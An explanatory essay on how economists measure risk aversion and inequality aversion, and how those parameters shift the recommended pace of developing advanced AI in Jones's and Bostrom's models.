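# How societies can measure attitudes to risk and inequality for long-term AI policy

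## What risk aversion and inequality aversion measure

Risk aversion is the willingness to give up some expected gain for a more certain outcome. Inequality aversion is the willingness to give up some of the total for a more equal distribution among people. Economists measure both when they assess policies whose effects are uncertain, uneven or far in the future, and they have done so mostly for climate change, health regulation and taxation. Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) poses the same kind of choices about how fast to develop it, how much danger to accept in the process, and how to share the gains.

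Risk aversion and inequality aversion both arise because an extra thousand dollars usually changes a poor person's life more than a rich person's. Economists call the benefit people get from what they consume "utility", and they assume that each further dollar adds less utility than the one before. In most work on risk and inequality, researchers try to estimate how fast the value of a further dollar falls.

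### The formula

The standard way to write this down is

u(c) = c^(1−γ) / (1−γ),

where c is a person's consumption (in many applications, income), u is utility and γ is the curvature parameter. At γ = 1 the expression would divide by zero, and the natural logarithm, u(c) = ln c, takes its place. When consumption rises by 1 percent, the value of a further dollar falls by about γ percent. At γ = 0 it does not fall at all. The letter varies between fields: climate economists mostly write η, and the British Treasury writes μ.

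Suppose a coin toss decides whether a person lives on 50,000 or 100,000 dollars a year. The average income is 75,000 dollars. The certain income that would be just as good is the one whose utility equals the average utility of the two outcomes. At γ = 2 the formula reduces to u = −1/c, so the two utilities are −1/50,000 and −1/100,000. Their average is −0.000015, which is the utility of an income of about 66,700 dollars.

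| γ | Certain income as good as the coin toss | Share of the average given up | Value of an extra dollar at 100,000, relative to 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75,000 | 0% | 1 |
| 1 | 70,700 | 5.7% | 1/2 |
| 2 | 66,700 | 11.1% | 1/4 |
| 5 | 58,600 | 21.9% | 1/32 |

The philosopher Hilary Greaves, in *Discounting for climate change*, calls the gap between the average and the certain income the risk premium. She cites the economist John Pratt's theorem that one utility function has higher curvature than another at every level of consumption if and only if it yields a larger risk premium for every gamble. Economists can therefore treat γ as a measure of risk aversion in general, not only of attitudes to one particular bet.

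If both incomes rise tenfold, so does the certain income, so at γ = 1 a toss between 500,000 and 1 million is worth about 707,000. Economists call this constant relative risk aversion. Greaves notes that they assume it only to keep the mathematics tractable. The assumption does little harm for small changes around present incomes. It matters far more for AI, because some scenarios involve people many times richer than those whose choices economists have studied, and a γ estimated at today's incomes may not hold for them.

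### From a gamble to a divided society

Suppose that, instead of a coin toss, half the population lives on 50,000 dollars and half on 100,000. The equal income that would produce the same total utility is 70,700 dollars at γ = 1, 66,700 at γ = 2 and 58,600 at γ = 5. These figures match those in the table because each half of the population enters the sum as a one-half chance did.

In 1970, the British economist Anthony Atkinson built a measure of inequality on this idea. According to *Comparing Income Distributions* (2021), he drew on the risk-aversion literature of the time, and his single parameter reflects the inequality aversion of a "judge" who compares distributions. The "equally distributed equivalent" is the income that, if everyone had it, the judge would consider as good as the actual distribution. Atkinson's index is the proportion by which this income falls short of the average.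 *Preferences for Equality in Environmental Outcomes* (Cropper, Krupnick and Raich, 2016) interprets the index as the largest share of total income that the judge would give up to have the rest divided equally. In the divided society above, that share is 5.7 percent at γ = 1 and 11.1 percent at γ = 2.

A social welfare function is a formula that combines the well-being of everyone affected into a single ranking of outcomes. Climate economists use Atkinson's most. Del Campo, Anthoff and Kornek describe its two extremes in *Inequality Aversion for Climate Policy*. When γ, the inequality aversion parameter, is zero, the ranking depends only on total consumption, however unequally it is distributed. As γ grows without limit, the consumption of the poorest person becomes all that matters.

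A thought experiment by the economist Arthur Okun helps explain the values in between. Someone carries money from a richer person to a poorer one in a leaky bucket, and a judge decides how much can leak before the transfer is no longer worthwhile. Under the formula, the fraction that must arrive is the ratio of the poorer person's income to the richer person's, raised to the power γ. If the incomes are 100,000 and 50,000 dollars, a judge with γ = 1 tolerates a loss of up to half. With γ = 2 the limit is three quarters, and with γ = 5 it is about 97 percent. Many people who find γ = 5 an unremarkable degree of caution about their own income would probably hesitate to endorse a 97 percent loss as tax policy.

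### Comparison across time

People who live at different dates also have different incomes, so γ enters here as well. Dasgupta (2008), in *Discounting climate change*, gives two reasons why a society might value an extra unit of consumption tomorrow less than one today: it may be impatient, and it may expect tomorrow's people to be richer. The Ramsey rule, which bears the name of the Cambridge mathematician Frank Ramsey, combines them:

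r = ρ + γg.

Here r is the discount rate on consumption and g is the yearly growth of consumption per person. Pure time preference, ρ, is the rate at which later well-being gets less weight only because it is later. The term γg follows from the utility formula. If consumption grows by 2 percent a year, the value of an extra dollar falls by about 2γ percent a year, so an investment must return at least that much to justify giving up consumption now. With ρ at zero and continuous compounding, the rule gives these figures.

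| Growth | γ | Discount rate | Present value of 100 dollars of extra consumption in 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1 | 2% | 37 dollars |
| 2% | 2 | 4% | 14 dollars |
| 10% | 1 | 10% | 67 cents |
| 10% | 2 | 20% | less than half a cent |

In a thought experiment about artificial general intelligence that goes well, the economist Chad Jones (2025) assumes growth of 10 percent a year. Compounded continuously for fifty years, that growth would make people about 148 times as rich. At γ = 2, an extra dollar would then count for 1/148², or about 1/22,000, as much as an extra dollar now.

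When ρ is zero, the rule gives future people's well-being full weight and discounts only the value of giving them one more dollar. If they were poorer than the present generation, g would be negative and an extra dollar for them would count for more than a dollar today. The rule applies only to small changes to a path of consumption that otherwise stays the same. A decision about AI that could change the growth rate itself, or end humanity, requires comparing whole futures, which no single discount rate can do.

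Even within its range, modest differences in the inputs can change the discount rate substantially. In the climate debate, Nicholas Stern used ρ = 0.1 percent, γ = 1 and growth of 1.3 percent, which gives a rate of 1.4 percent. William Nordhaus used ρ = 1 percent, γ = 2 and growth of 2 percent, which gives 5 percent. A benefit of 100 dollars a century away is worth about 25 dollars today at Stern's rate and 67 cents at Nordhaus's. Greaves attributes their disagreement over how far to cut emissions almost entirely to the difference in their rates.

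Part of the gap is ρ, and ethicists have long disputed whether ρ should be zero. The main argument for zero is impartiality, since curing a headache does the same good in any year. Greaves adds an argument from the economist Tyler Cowen. Suppose Sarah could live in this century or the next, she would be slightly better off in the next, and nobody else's well-being depends on when she lives. Living later is then better for her and worse for no one, yet it can rank lower if ρ is positive.

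Against a zero rate, Kenneth Arrow calculated that under plausible-looking assumptions it would oblige the present generation to save more than two thirds of its income for successors who will be richer anyway. This is a serious objection, but it applies to the combination of ρ and γ rather than to ρ = 0 alone. Several economists, including Dasgupta, respond by raising γ, which, like raising ρ, reduces how much the present generation should save. Another objection is that an undiscounted sum over an endless future may have no finite value. Any positive ρ, however small, would solve that problem, so the objection does not support a rate of 1 or 2 percent. Finally, some authors argue that governments should discount future well-being because their citizens do. That argument depends on whose preferences a government ought to follow, which cannot be determined from the formula.

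Official practice often adds a separate term for catastrophe. The UK government's *Findings and Recommendations Green Book Discount Rate Review* recorded the rule in place going into the 2026 review, which combined pure time preference of 0.5 percent, γ = 1 and growth of 2 percent. A further 1 percent for catastrophic risk brought the total to 3.5 percent. The catastrophe term allows for the chance that benefits never arrive, whereas ρ discounts them for arriving late. A fixed yearly figure suits dangers that the policy being assessed cannot affect. If the policy could raise or lower the danger, as a decision about advanced AI might, the danger should be counted among the policy's possible outcomes and not in the discount rate.

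### Why one symbol does three jobs

Economists use the same γ for the coin toss, the divided society and the comparison between generations because they assume that one utility function can be added up over chances, people and dates. A government could, without contradicting itself, hold that the coin toss is worth 70,700 dollars to the person who faces it (γ = 1) and that a society split between those incomes is no better than one in which everyone has 58,600 dollars (γ = 5).

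The best-known defence of using a single number for both risk aversion and inequality aversion comes from John Harsanyi. He imagines someone choosing between societies without knowing whose place they will take, with an equal chance of each. An unequal society is then a gamble for the chooser, so their attitude to risk determines what their attitude to inequality should be. Dasgupta extends the argument to generations by supposing that the chooser does not know which one they will live in. Del Campo and colleagues also find some appeal in treating differences between people, dates and uncertain states of the world alike.

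The defence works only for those who accept that the veil of ignorance captures everything wrong with inequality, and Greaves lists reasons to doubt that it does. Some people think unequal resources are unfair in themselves, a concern that doesn't arise in a private gamble. Others point to the psychological and social harm of living among people who have more, which arises between contemporaries but hardly at all between people born a century apart. On that view, γ should be higher within a generation than across generations. Surveys also suggest that most people do not use the same number for every kind of choice. *Siblings, not triplets* (Giles Atkinson, Dietz and colleagues, 2009) found that attitudes to risk, inequality and time were only weakly correlated. *Diminishing Marginal Utility Revisited* (Kimball, Reck and colleagues, 2024) found median curvatures from 0.6 to 13.2, depending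 on the kind of choice.

Using γ for all three attitudes can hide what drives a result. In the simple Ramsey rule, a higher γ weakens the case for cutting emissions, because the beneficiaries will be richer on average. Once a model includes risk and inequality, a higher γ also strengthens the case, by giving more weight to the regions and scenarios in which the victims of climate change are poorer than those who pay to prevent it. An analyst who raises γ from 1 to 2 sees only the net effect. As alternatives, Del Campo and colleagues point to Epstein and Zin's 1989 separation of risk from time, and to a recent model by Berger and Emmerling with separate parameters for risk, inequality within a generation and inequality across generations.

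Even with those refinements, the simple sum cannot reflect a special attitude to collective risk, meaning a risk that strikes everyone in a group together or nobody. The expected total is the same whether each person's income depends on a separate coin toss or a single toss settles everyone's income.

### Income, years of life and well-being

A value of γ applies only to the thing it describes, so a figure for income cannot simply be carried over to years of life. At γ = 2, where u = −1/c, utility has a ceiling. Going from 50,000 to 100,000 dollars takes a person halfway to it, so unlimited wealth would be worth only twice as much as that one doubling. Logarithmic utility has no ceiling, and every doubling adds the same amount. Jones gives this as the reason why, in economic models with γ of 2 or more, higher consumption justifies so little existential risk (the risk of human extinction or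 a permanent loss of comparable size). He argues that further goods add little at high incomes, while further years in which to enjoy them remain valuable.

The usual method of adding up utility year by year assumes that people are neutral to risk about length of life, whatever γ is for income. At a steady income, forty years contain twice the utility of twenty, so a coin toss between twenty and forty more years of life is exactly as good as a certain thirty. Someone could be more cautious. If the same formula were applied to years of life with γ = 2, the toss would be worth a certain 26.7 years. But evidence for such a value would have to come from choices about length of life, not from studies of wages or insurance against financial loss.

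For any γ above 1, the formula gives negative utility at every income, as if being alive were worse than being dead. Economists who weigh income against survival therefore add a constant that sets the value of a year of life relative to being dead. The constant does not affect choices between gambles over income alone, so it cannot be estimated from data on those choices.

Health risks need their own version of Atkinson's measure because a higher risk is worse. Cropper and colleagues constructed one and gave 913 American internet users, a sample they did not claim was representative, choices about both health and income. The average respondent would accept a 22 percent rise in average health risk to have risks spread equally, but only a 5 percent fall in average income to have incomes spread equally. These percentages depend partly on how unequal the distributions in the questions are, so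 they do not translate directly into two values of γ, but they are a reason not to assume that people care equally about equality in everything.

A third kind of inequality aversion concerns well-being. Prioritarians hold that a gain in well-being matters more when it goes to someone who is badly off, even after allowing for the fact that money does more for the poor. Dasgupta sees no need for a separate principle, because a utilitarian who is averse to inequality in consumption already gives less weight to a rich person's extra dollar. He has a point about consumption, but his argument does not cover the case of two people with equal incomes, one of whom is chronically ill.

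Kaplow and Weisbach (2011), in *Discount rates, social judgments, individuals' risk preferences, and uncertainty*, work out how the two layers combine. Let α be the curvature of utility over consumption and β the curvature of social welfare over utility. The overall curvature over consumption is then

γ = 1 − (1 − α)(1 − β).

If α and β are both 0.5, society's aversion to unequal consumption is 0.75, not their sum of 1. With α = 2 and β = 0.5 it is 1.5, so adding concern for equality appears to make society less averse to unequal consumption. This again happens because utility is negative when α is above 1, and Kaplow and Weisbach note that using negative values of β restores the expected direction. They also show that β can matter much less than α in rich societies, because its weight shrinks as the marginal utility of consumption falls relative to the average.

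### A taste about one's own risks and a judgement about others

Risk aversion and inequality aversion call for different kinds of evidence. How averse people are to risks they bear themselves is a fact about them, which researchers can in principle measure. How much inequality among other people is acceptable is a value judgement. A person may have either aversion without the other. For example, someone who buys every insurance policy on offer may be indifferent to how income is distributed.

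Kaplow and Weisbach criticize analysts who declare that γ should be 2 without distinguishing α from β. Those analysts would have to hold that adding up utilities is not egalitarian enough if people turned out to be nearly indifferent to risk, but too egalitarian if people turned out to have an α above 2. A discovery about how people behave under uncertainty should not reverse an ethical position. Kaplow and Weisbach conclude that α should come from evidence, and that anyone who wants a β other than zero, the utilitarian value, should justify it explicitly.

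That division is harder to make in a questionnaire than in theory. Cropper and colleagues described two programmes to reduce cancer risk in a state, one of which left the risks unequal between two regions. In one version, respondents knew nobody in the state, so they were judging only for strangers. In the other, they lived in the state but didn't know in which region, so their own safety was also at stake. In both versions, the median respondent accepted a 50 percent increase in average risk in exchange for equal risks. The matching medians are reassuring but may be a coincidence, since people in focus groups had differed widely in how much they thought about themselves and how much about society.

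Even a perfect measurement of either attitude would not establish that policy should adopt it. Greaves observes that people's use of a certain γ does not immediately show that anyone ought to use it, although an analyst who departs from it should be ready to explain why most people are mistaken. The inference is harder to justify for AI than for insurance. A person's willingness to accept a 1 percent chance of death for a much higher income reveals something about her own α and how she values her life, but it does not show whether a company or a government may impose that chance on her neighbours.

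## How the parameters change the answer in models of advanced AI

In 2026, some writers on AI are calling for a pause or a ban on developing the most advanced systems, while others reply that people will also die because of delay. How a society weighs risk and inequality directly affects that choice, and a few simple models show how much. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) examines how long a society should use an AI that speeds up economic growth but could cause human extinction. When γ rises from 1 to 2, the recommended time falls from forty years to less than five. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) examines when to launch an AI that could cure ageing. In that model, a higher γ usually delays the recommended launch by less than two years. Much of the difference arises because the two models apply γ to different quantities.

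### How long to use a dangerous technology

Jones supposes that AI raises the growth of consumption per person to a rate g and adds a chance δ of human extinction for each year of use. After T years of use, consumption has grown by a factor of e^(gT), and the chance that humanity has survived is e^(−δT). For simplicity, all the growth and danger arrive at once, and survivors then consume the same amount forever. Society chooses the T with the highest expected utility, counting death as zero utility.

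One more year of use brings growth of g and a chance δ of losing everything. It is worthwhile as long as

δ · v(c) ≤ g, where v(c) = u(c) / (u′(c) · c).

Here u′(c) is the utility of one more dollar, so v(c) is the value of a year of life, expressed in years of consumption. Society should stop using the AI when v(c) rises to g/δ. Population size and pure time preference don't affect the stopping point, because both scale the gains and the losses equally.

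Jones bases today's value of v on a value of a statistical life of about 10 million dollars. This is the amount people pay for a small cut in the risk of death, scaled up to one expected death avoided. Spread over the forty years a 40-year-old American might still live, it comes to 250,000 dollars a year, or roughly six times average consumption of 40,000 dollars. He sets g at 10 percent, five times the American average of the past 150 years. For δ he tries 1 and 2 percent, and admits that he made up both numbers.

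At δ = 1 percent, g/δ is 10, so people should keep using the AI until the value of a year of life, v, rises from today's six years of consumption to ten. How much richer they must become depends on γ. If today's consumption is 1, logarithmic utility (γ = 1) gives v = 6 + ln c, which reaches 10 when consumption has grown 55-fold. That takes forty years and carries a one-in-three chance of extinction. At γ = 2, v = 7c − 1, which reaches 10 when consumption has grown 57 percent. That takes 4.5 years and carries a risk of about 4 percent. At γ = 3, consumption must grow 27 percent, which takes 2.4 years and carries a risk of about 2 percent.

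The value of δ matters just as much. At 2 percent, g/δ is 5, which is below today's 6, so for all of these values of γ the AI should never run. The table shows the best length of use and the resulting total extinction risk. The rows for 0.5 and 1.5 percent come from applying Jones's formula to values of δ that he did not report.

| Yearly extinction risk (δ) | γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
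| 0.5% | 140 years, 50% | 11 years, 5.3% | 5.7 years, 2.8% |
| 1% | 40 years, 33% | 4.5 years, 4.4% | 2.4 years, 2.4% |
| 1.5% | 6.7 years, 9.5% | 0.9 years, 1.4% | 0.5 years, 0.7% |
| 2% | no use | no use | no use |

With logarithmic utility, making the technology safer can increase the total risk worth taking. Halving the yearly risk from 1 to 0.5 percent raises that total from a third to a half, because society keeps using the technology for another century. At γ = 2 or 3, the total barely changes. A survey that established γ beyond doubt would therefore rule out the most extreme gambles, but a government deciding whether to start would still need to know whether δ is above or below about 1.7 percent.

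### Why a ceiling on utility makes society cautious

The drop between γ = 1 and γ = 2 occurs because utility has a ceiling at γ = 2 but not at γ = 1, where it is logarithmic. In Jones's calibration at γ = 2, a year of life at today's American consumption has a utility of 6, and no amount of consumption could raise it above 7. Even unlimited wealth would therefore add only a sixth to the value of Americans' lives, while extinction would take away all of it.

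Jones tests this in a second version of the model with a singularity, which here means that consumption immediately becomes infinite. Society faces a one-time risk of extinction when it adopts the AI, and Jones calculates the highest risk worth accepting. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year and 1 percent of people die each year, which gives a life expectancy of 100 years.

| Highest extinction risk worth accepting | γ = 1.01 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
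|---|---|---|---|
| 10% growth | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| 10% growth, mortality halved | 57% | 29% | 26.5% |
| Infinite consumption | 93% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| Infinite consumption, mortality halved | 95% | 30% | 27% |

If γ is exactly 1 (logarithmic utility), any risk short of certain extinction would be worth taking for infinite consumption. Jones finds this unappealing and notes that much of economics uses a γ above 1. This is a reason to doubt logarithmic utility at extreme levels of wealth, but it does not show that γ is 2 at ordinary levels.

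Much less caution is warranted if AI halves mortality. In this version, the value of the future shrinks by 2 percent a year, with 1 percent for mortality and 1 percent for time preference, net of births. If AI cuts mortality to 0.5 percent, that value shrinks by only 1.5 percent a year, which makes the future worth a third more. For that gain, people should accept up to a 25 percent chance of losing the future, even if extra consumption means nothing to them. This accounts for most of the 26 to 30 percent in the table. Jones describes lower mortality as "in the same units" as existential risk, because the ceiling does not apply to extra years of life.

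Giving more weight to the future can raise or lower the acceptable risk. Jones lowers the rate of time preference net of births from 1 percent to −0.45 percent. If AI delivers infinite consumption but doesn't lengthen lives, the acceptable risk at γ = 2 falls from 7.1 to 3.1 percent, because the future that could be lost counts for more. If AI also halves mortality, the acceptable risk rises from 30 to 91 percent. Part of the increase comes from additional people, since Jones holds the birth rate constant and the population grows faster when fewer people die. In an alternative with a fixed number of births and a doubling of lifespans, the acceptable risk is 50 percent. The 91 percent figure is best treated with caution, because undiscounted sums respond strongly to small changes in their inputs.

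### Rich and poor under the same γ

Jones notes that poorer people would accept more risk than richer ones, because extra consumption benefits them more. How much they differ also depends on γ. At γ = 2, someone with half the average American's consumption would accept a yearly extinction risk of up to 4 percent for growth of 10 percent, while someone with twice the average would accept only 0.8 percent. With logarithmic utility, the limits are 1.9 and 1.5 percent, so the two would nearly agree.

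The same calculation shows a problem with applying American numbers to the whole world. At γ = 2, Jones's formula gives a year of life no value when consumption falls to a seventh of the American average, or about 5,700 dollars. At γ = 3, the threshold is about 11,000 dollars. Many people live on less and plainly value their lives. A global planner who used these values of γ with a single constant for the worth of being alive would treat their survival as a loss. Either the constant has to come from evidence on how poor people value their own safety, or the formula has to change at low incomes.

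### When faster growth makes the future safer

In Jones's first model, each percentage point of growth adds the same existential risk, so doubling both g and δ changes only the timing. Leopold Aschenbrenner disputed that premise in a 2020 working paper, *Existential Risk and Growth*, and later developed the argument with the economist Philip Trammell. In his model, as Jones summarises it, existential risk rises with total consumption and falls with spending on protection. Humanity may be living through a "time of perils", with enough technology to endanger itself but too little wealth to pay for adequate safety. Faster growth could then raise the odds of long-run survival by shortening that period, even if it increased the danger in the near term.

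If the dangerous period lasts a century and carries a yearly extinction risk of 0.2 percent, the total risk is 18 percent. If society gets through it in fifty years at the same yearly risk, the total falls to 9.5 percent. But if moving twice as fast also doubles the yearly risk, the total is still 18 percent.

The high γ that makes a society reluctant to gamble on AI also makes growth a stronger route to safety. As people grow richer, further consumption matters less to them and survival matters more, so they become willing to spend a larger share of income on safety. In Jones's calibration, doubling consumption raises the value of a year of life from 6 to 13 years of consumption at γ = 2, but only to 6.7 with logarithmic utility. This route to safety requires growth that comes from something other than the dangerous technology, and for advanced AI the two may be hard to separate. Aschenbrenner's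 mechanism also needs time for wealth to turn into working protection, and an AI that raised growth to 10 percent a year might not leave enough time.

### When to launch an AI that could end ageing

Bostrom leaves consumption aside and counts years of life. He considers superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and compares launching it with risky surgery for an illness that will otherwise prove fatal. His analysis covers only the interests of people who are alive now. On average they have about 40 years left. If a successful launch reduced everyone's mortality to that of a healthy 20-year-old, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. Launching raises life expectancy if

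(1 − x) · 1,400 > 40,

where x is the chance that the AI kills everyone. The break-even value of x is 97.1 percent.

That figure depends almost entirely on ending ageing. If life expectancy rose only from 40 to 60 years, the break-even would be 33.3 percent. The original figure also gives a year of life in the thirty-fourth century the same weight as next year. With pure time preference of 3 percent a year, which Bostrom uses as a medium value, the original comparison gives a break-even of about 44 percent. If life after the launch were also twice as good as life now, the break-even would be about 72 percent.

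A society can also wait while researchers make the AI safer. Each year of delay costs about 2.5 percent of the present population their chance of a much longer life. In return, the risk of catastrophe falls by some fraction. Without discounting, the best moment to launch is when the remaining risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r),

where m₀ is yearly mortality before the launch, m₁ is mortality afterwards and r is the yearly rate at which safety work reduces the risk. If researchers remove 10 percent of the remaining risk each year, the threshold is about 19 percent. Very slow safety work favours an early launch because waiting achieves little, and very fast work makes a long wait unnecessary. The longest delays come in between, when the initial risk is high.

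Bostrom then adds risk aversion over length of life. He observes that few people would accept a coin toss between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying immediately. He applies the standard utility formula to each outcome's total of discounted, quality-adjusted life-years, which gives more weight to years of better life. Health economists who study how people value length of life typically find that utility grows with duration raised to a power between 0.65 and 0.85. The risk-aversion parameter γ is 1 minus that power, so it ranges from 0.15 to 0.35, and Bostrom uses 0.26 as his central value.

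The tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* show how each assumption changes the launch date. In the rows below, safety work removes 10 percent of the remaining risk each year, and each column keeps the assumptions of the columns to its left.

| Initial risk of catastrophe | All life-years equal | 3% time preference | Life twice as good after launch | γ = 0.26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | no delay | no delay | no delay | no delay |
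| 20% | 8 months | 2.6 years | no delay | 1.1 years |
| 50% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years | 8.4 years |
| 80% | 13.8 years | 15.8 years | 11.1 years | 12.5 years |
| 95% | 15.5 years | 17.4 years | 12.8 years | 14.1 years |

Adding risk aversion (γ = 0.26) delays the launch by one to two years wherever the initial risk is 20 percent or more. The assumption about quality of life has a larger effect and brings the launch forward. Risk aversion matters more when safety work is slow. If researchers remove only 1 percent of the risk a year and the initial risk is 50 percent, it changes the best policy from an immediate launch to a wait of 4.4 years. Even the risk-averse policy is bold by ordinary standards. If the initial risk is 50 percent and researchers remove 10 percent of the risk a year, it means launching with about a one-in-five chance of killing everyone.

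γ has a small effect partly because its value is small. Someone with γ = 0.26 and 40 years left would accept a coin toss between immediate death and about 102 more years of life. Many people would probably refuse, which suggests that a value from health economics studies may understate people's caution when their whole life is at stake. Those studies also concern lifespans that people know from experience, and nobody has lived for centuries.

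In a more detailed version, Bostrom assumes that safety work speeds up once researchers have a finished system to study, then slows as they run out of tractable problems. The best policy is then often to finish the system quickly and pause for a few months or years before full deployment. He summarises this as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The benefit depends on whether decision-makers use the pause to test the system and are willing to act on bad results.

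### Why priority to the worse-off brings the launch forward

In Bostrom's model, aversion to risk delays the launch and aversion to inequality brings it forward. People who are old, ill or poor have less to lose from a failed launch and more to gain from a successful one, and those near death cannot wait for a safer system. A prioritarian gives these people extra weight and would therefore launch sooner than someone who adds up everyone's life-years. Using one γ for both attitudes would hide this conflict.

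Bostrom argues that people in poor countries have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries, because their lower life expectancy outweighs their youth. He therefore does not think that having younger populations gives the world's poor a reason to prefer a later date.

The argument also depends on who counts as badly off. If the worst off are those with the fewest years left, the old receive more weight and the best launch date is earlier, but if they are those who have lived the fewest years, the young receive more weight and the date is later. Bostrom rejects the second measure. He imagines two people, aged 10 and 20, who will both die at 30, and a single dose of a drug that would let one of them live to 50. He sees no reason why the younger should have the stronger claim.

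He takes more seriously the idea that a life is complete at about seventy and that later years add little. On that view the launch should come much later, because the young could lose a full life and the old have little left to gain. He answers that people confuse old age with the illness and loneliness that now accompany it. In one study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year of life for excellent health. This is good evidence that old people value staying alive, but weaker evidence about how valuable life would be after 800 years.

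Bostrom assumes in his calculation that everyone gets the longer life, and he leaves aside who would benefit most. If treatments reached the rich first, or went mainly to citizens of the country that led in AI, the worst-off would bear the full risk for a smaller share of the gain. Inequality aversion could then favour waiting.

### One letter, two quantities

| | Jones | Bostrom |
|---|---|---|
| What γ applies to | Consumption within a year | Total discounted, quality-adjusted years of life |
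| Values | 1, 2 and 3, by assumption | 0.26, from health economics |
| Attitude to risk about length of life | Neutral | Slightly averse |
| How greater wealth enters | Through utility, with a ceiling if γ is above 1 | As part of a higher quality of life |
| Whose lives count | Everyone alive at each date, including people born later | People alive now |

Bostrom is more cautious than Jones about years of life, even though 0.26 is much smaller than 2, because Jones assumes no risk aversion over years of life. A γ of 2 from a study of income cannot be used in Bostrom's formula, because at any γ of 1 or more, the utility of having no further life is minus infinity. Even a one-in-a-billion risk of immediate death would then rule out a launch today.

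A common case shows how much of the gap comes from longevity. If AI raised growth to 10 percent and life expectancy to 1,400 years, Jones's second model would give an acceptable extinction risk of about 50 percent at γ = 2 and 48 percent at γ = 3. Once very long lives are possible, the curvature of utility over consumption hardly affects the acceptable risk. A government using either model would learn more by asking how people value a longer life, and judging whether AI could provide it, than by estimating γ for income again.

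Bostrom's assumption that life after the launch is twice as good also fits poorly with a γ of 2 for consumption. In Jones's calibration, no amount of consumption could raise the value of a year by more than a sixth, so the doubling would have to come mostly from better health or other things that money does not buy.

### Objections to the models

The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that Bostrom considers only people alive today, although Bostrom's earlier work emphasised the vast number who might live later. Bostrom states this restriction openly, which Häggström regards as a way to avoid responsibility for reckless conclusions. In a note introducing the web version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom stresses that finding the best timeline overall would require considering factors the paper leaves out. He has also told critics that he does not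 endorse the restricted view as the whole truth, but that it may form part of a sound one and deserves separate study. This is a fair defence of the method, but it means that the 97 percent figure alone cannot establish what humanity should do.

Häggström also argues that Bostrom replaces people's actual preferences with a calculation about their well-being. He expects that an average person, asked what risk of an AI catastrophe they would accept for a thousand-year life, would find the question absurd and would not accept even 1 percent. He offers no survey to support this, but people care about things other than their own lifespan, and the effect on the model can be large. Suppose that humanity would certainly survive without AI, and that each living person valued humanity's survival beyond their own death as much as 1,400 years of their own life. The break-even risk would then fall from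 97 to 49 percent. If they valued it ten times as much, the risk would fall to about 9 percent.

Bostrom argues that concern for other people roughly cancels out, because an old person may want a later launch for a grandchild's sake, while a young person may want an earlier one for a grandparent's. This works for relatives who are alive now, but it does not cover a wish that humanity should continue, because no opposing wish offsets it.

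Häggström's remaining complaint is that Bostrom never mentions consent. Häggström thinks that building superintelligence should require the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population. Bostrom says that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy, but this does not answer the complaint.

Both models also leave out any special attitude to collective risk. Jones points out that his planner treats a certain loss of 10 percent of the population as equivalent to a 10 percent chance of extinction, and that many people would consider extinction worse. Bostrom notes that his probability of doom could equally stand for the expected fraction of people who die. On that reading, his simplest model would justify a launch that was certain to kill 96 percent of humanity and give the rest 1,400 years each. Hardly anyone would accept that, for reasons of fairness between the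 dead and the survivors, which a sum of life-years does not measure. Jones's figure of 6 for the value of a year of life has the same limitation, since it comes from what individuals pay to reduce small risks to themselves.

Bostrom's preference for speed also assumes that people will keep dying at about the present rate until the launch. He tests this assumption in one scenario where a dangerous system is available immediately, carries a 50 percent risk and becomes safer quickly at first. The best pause is 1.3 years at present mortality. If other medical advances had already reduced mortality to the level he expects from superintelligence, the best pause would be 6.3 years, or 14.9 years with a time preference of 1.5 percent instead of 3 percent. Progress against ageing by other means would therefore weaken the case for speed, but he does not estimate how likely such progress is.

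But Bostrom also lists ways a pause could go wrong. Development could move to less careful countries or into military programmes. Computing power could accumulate during the pause and make later progress more abrupt, and a temporary ban could become permanent. Neither his equations nor Jones's include these possibilities. If they are likely, no government could choose the launch dates in the tables without also changing the risk.

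## Estimates inferred from behaviour and from existing policy

Economists can estimate γ from what people pay for insurance, how much they save and how long they work, or from how governments tax and spend. They calculate which γ would make those choices consistent with the utility formula, without asking anyone about risk or inequality. For income, many of the results lie between 1 and 2.

### Insurance, saving and work

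Suppose a household with an income of 50,000 dollars has a 10 percent chance of losing 20,000 of it, an expected loss of 2,000 dollars. Under the formula, the household would pay up to 2,490 dollars for full cover at γ = 1, 3,125 at γ = 2 and about 6,030 at γ = 5. Researchers can therefore infer the household's γ from the highest premium it accepts.

The method gives implausible estimates for small losses. Some people pay 100 dollars to avoid a 4 percent chance of losing 500, for example by choosing home insurance with a lower deductible. At the same income, that choice implies a γ of about 310. Anyone with such a γ would refuse a coin toss that risked losing 500 dollars, however large the possible gain. Hardly anyone is that cautious, so something other than curvature must explain the purchase, perhaps a dislike of losses or a misjudged probability.

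Saving provides another estimate of γ. If people save until the return just compensates them for waiting, the Ramsey rule can be rearranged to γ = (r − ρ)/g. *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (Freeman and Groom, 2026), an independent report for the British Treasury, puts the real yield on government bonds (r) at about 2 percent, growth (g) at 1.5 percent and pure time preference (ρ) at 0.5 percent. Those figures give γ = 1. The report also subtracts half a percentage point from the rate for rare economic disasters, because people who fear a slump save more and accept lower returns. With that correction, γ is 1.3, or 1.7 if ρ is also set to zero.

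Bond yields also move for reasons unrelated to people's γ. Freeman and Groom attribute part of the recent gap between bond yields and the official discount rate to central banks' bond purchases. At a real yield of −1 percent, the uncorrected calculation would give γ = −1, which would imply that an extra dollar matters more to the rich than to the poor.

Share prices point to a much higher γ. British shares return about 5 percentage points a year more than safe bonds. In the standard model, this premium cannot exceed the product of γ, the volatility of consumption growth and the volatility of share returns. If those volatilities were 2 and 16 percent, γ would have to be at least about 16. Allowing for rare disasters lowers this minimum, but the result then depends on how likely and severe the analyst thinks they are.

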